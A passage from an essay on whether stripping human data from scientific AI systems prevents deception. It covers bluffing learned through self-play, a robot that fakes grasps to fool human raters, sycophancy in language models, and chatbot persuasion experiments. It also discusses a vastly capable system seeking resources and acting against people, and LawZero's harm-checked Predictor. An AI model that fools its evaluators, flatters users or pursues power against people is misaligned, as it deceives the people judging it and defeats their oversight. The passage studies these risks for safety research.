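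Shah accepted during the conversation that feedback in training can also give a system information about people. If developers reward a system only for its results, such as a correct solution to an equation, the reward need not depend much on who checks them. But developers may also want to reward good reasoning, to avoid a system that gets right answers in dangerous ways. The system then learns which steps look reasonable to people. Shah estimated that this kind of feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by about ten, but would add only about 1 percent in a sales or marketing system. He said he had made up the ten, so it shouldn't be given much weight. But if he is right that the feedback adds more human information than the physics data contains, a developer who carefully cleans the data and then has people grade the system's reasoning is removing only the smaller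 source.

Withholding such feedback also has a drawback, because the system would have to discover how to reason by something like evolution and might end up reasoning in ways that people can't follow. Garrabrant acknowledged this, and argued only that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and that the one without human models was getting too little attention. Shah considered a plan built on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work, partly because he doubted that developers could get good general scientific reasoning from a system that hadn't learned it from people. He accepted AlphaFold as proof that this is possible for narrow tasks.

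Shah also worried about what happens as a STEM AI becomes more capable. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people, but ignorant of them, would fail to trick them. But he thought a vastly more capable system with its own goals would probably seek more resources, and so have a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might learn about them quickly and then act against them. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever.

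The traces in ChEMBL would hardly matter to a system that can watch people or read what they write to it, because it wouldn't need to infer what they are like from their choice of reagents. Developers who fear manipulation or deception should worry more about what the system can observe after training than about what its training data reveals.

### Facts that have to stay hidden

Christiano's objection in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* applies even to a system that never observes anyone. He compares hiding human nature from an AI to "security through obscurity", the security term for relying on nobody finding out how a system works. Good cryptography assumes that an attacker knows everything about the method except a secret key, which can be replaced if it leaks. People can't replace human nature, and the AI they would be hiding it from keeps getting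 better at learning.

He also explains how a small leak of information about people could make a question-answering system less honest. This information may not help the system report what it knows, but it does help it predict what the people judging its answers would say. Any leak therefore favours predicting the judges over reporting honestly, and training could produce something between the two. For example, a chemistry system that knows how much chemists trust pH 8 can use this to predict the grades they will give, but not the reaction.

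This is the best argument that grade 3 traces matter, but the knowledge helps only where chemists make predictable errors. Christiano tolerates moderate leakage and also accepts that hiding information about people defeats the particular arguments for failure he made in two earlier posts. Still, he strongly prefers methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans.

His objection is also stronger for some facts than for others. A better learner will recognise more laboratories from their molecules. But skill can't replace missing evidence, as with titotal's apples, and chemical records may contain almost no evidence about how people respond to flattery.

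### Bluffing without human data

Some deception requires no facts about people. In the first half of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann analysed simplified versions of poker and found that the best strategies include bluffing. A small game shows why.

The pot holds one chip. Vera draws a winning or a losing card with equal probability, and Max can't see it. She can check or bet one more chip. If she checks, the card determines who gets the pot. If she bets, Max can fold and let her take the pot, or call by matching her chip, in which case the card determines who wins.

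If Vera bets only with winning cards, Max will learn to fold whenever she bets, and she will win half a chip per game on average. Suppose instead that she also bets with half of her losing cards. One in three of her bets is then a bluff. When Max calls, he wins two chips against a bluff and loses one against a winning card:

⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0

He does no better by calling than by folding. His best defence is to call half the time, which makes bluffing no better for Vera on average than checking. With a winning card, she now gets one chip when he folds and two when he calls, for an average of 1.5. With a losing card, she averages zero. Overall, she wins 0.75 chips per game, 50% more than when she never bluffed.

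A program can find this strategy by playing against a copy of itself. If the program never bluffs, the copy learns to fold when the program bets. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so the program bluffs more until the copy learns to call. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly calculates how much better each alternative move would have done and shifts towards the better ones. In a two-player game, the average of the strategies played during training approaches the balanced mix.

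Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 with a strategy it computed by playing against copies of itself, without any record of human games. DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, in a similar way. It also learned to bluff, and in 2022 it ranked among the top three players on a large online platform.

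Removing human data therefore doesn't rule out deception as a strategy. A system can learn it without human examples if its training includes competition with hidden information, and a system that studied all of mathematics would find von Neumann's game theory in the textbooks.

But poker is unusually easy for such a learner. The rules specify every possible message and what each outcome is worth, so the program can work out how a sensible opponent should respond. Diplomacy, a game of shifting alliances among seven players, is harder. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent from scratch on a version without messages, and its style of play was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, negotiated successfully with people in ordinary language, but it had learned from many thousands of human games and conversations.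 A system without human data can learn that a false signal may help it win, but it can't learn which promises people will believe.

### Learning to fool an evaluator

Human feedback can supply what a clean dataset lacks. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

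This robot was trained on no text and no dataset about human vision. It tried many movements, people approved of some, and training made those more common. Suppose that one random movement in a hundred is a real grasp, one in ten only looks like a grasp, and people reward both equally. Fake grasps are then ten times as common as real ones among the rewarded movements, so the robot will probably learn to fake a grasp first. The ratings, which were also the training objective, supplied the information about where human depth perception fails, and the fake grasps reached the raters through the video.

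According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the same mechanism helps explain the behaviour of today's language models. Developers reward them for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict raters would approve of. But raters can fall for deception and flattery, or miss a scheme. Bengio's most familiar example is sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear because such answers often score better than true ones.

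For STEM AI, the developers' choice of feedback may therefore matter more than traces in the data. If chemists reward whichever proposals they find convincing, the system will learn what convinces chemists, even if its training data contains no trace of them. If the reward is the yield of an actual reaction, the reward won't teach the system what convinces chemists, though the system might learn to exploit faults in the measuring equipment.

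### What made chatbots persuasive

Experiments on persuasion show roughly how much influence the full set of ingredients can produce. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and which of eight persuasion strategies to use. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

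The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.76 points. Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may well be more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked what the effect depended on:

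| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.32 |
| Imitating 9,000 successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

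The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

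Personalisation helped little, adding no more than one point even when it used details such as the person's age, political views or own explanation of their opinion. Strategies from psychology, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The best strategy was to supply a lot of information, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

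All 19 models had been trained on enormous amounts of human text, so they could already hold a conversation, write something that sounds like an argument and pick out facts people find relevant. The experiment measured what further changes added to these abilities, so it can't show how persuasive a model would be without them, or whether a system full of scientific facts has most of what it needs to persuade people.

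The model that predicted changes of opinion is the purest example of a grade 4 human model. It was trained on 56,283 conversations, each of which included an attempt to change a person's mind and a record of how far their opinion moved. Scientific records lack this kind of data. ChEMBL, for example, has millions of values, but none of them records an attempt to persuade someone or its effect.

### Keeping the statements and naming the speaker

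If so much depends on the objective, developers might try to control it and let the system learn about people. This is the approach of Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the latest formal description of the design.

The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, developers sort the data into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company declares its product safe. The data records that the company said so on a certain day, and the Predictor has to estimate from all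 the evidence whether the product is safe.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, including its boasts, threats and lies. The Predictor would instead learn to explain why somebody wrote them. For every recorded claim, one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Predictor to learn about people and predict planning and deception accurately, without having any stake in the outcome.

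They try to ensure this through what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers may reward the Predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Raters' approval, which taught the robot hand its trick, plays no part. A separate check controls the channel. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds of some harm H that its designers have specified:

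logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

Here Q is the Predictor's probability, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If the difference reaches a set threshold, the system gives no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the system doesn't answer.

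The Predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident, for example by underestimating harm whenever that served some hidden plan. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Assuming C exists, the proof takes a few lines, so the main question is whether R and C are small.

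To suggest that R is tiny, they imagine a harmful plan that needs 10,000 separate misjudgements. If 1 percent of Predictors make each one, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the numbers illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure means very little without independence, because a single fault that made the Predictor underestimate every harm would cause all 10,000 errors together. If 1 percent of Predictors had that fault, the share would be 1 percent. Training must include questions about harm, which should penalise such a fault, but the claim that R is small remains a conjecture.

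Scientist AI also wouldn't remove the traces in scientific data. If developers file the IC50 of 41 nanomolar in the entry for CHEMBL68920 as a direct measurement, the Predictor has to treat it as fact, even if somebody confused two units when copying it. If they file it as a claim from a particular paper, the Predictor can allow for such mistakes, but it needs the source to estimate how reliable the value is. The source provides grade 2 information without a classifier. Scientist AI developers would therefore keep the source, which STEM AI developers would delete to hide the chemist.

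Nobody seems to have published a test of the Predictor yet. Bengio and colleagues list what sorting the data must achieve, but they don't give a finished method and leave empirical validation to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Even if the Predictor works as intended, people could supply the objective it lacks. Someone could ask how likely a voter is to change her mind after reading each of twelve messages, and then send her the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues used their model of opinion change this way. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse of honest predictions, so only the check on harmful releases could prevent it, and only if the designers had thought to count this kind of persuasion as a harm.
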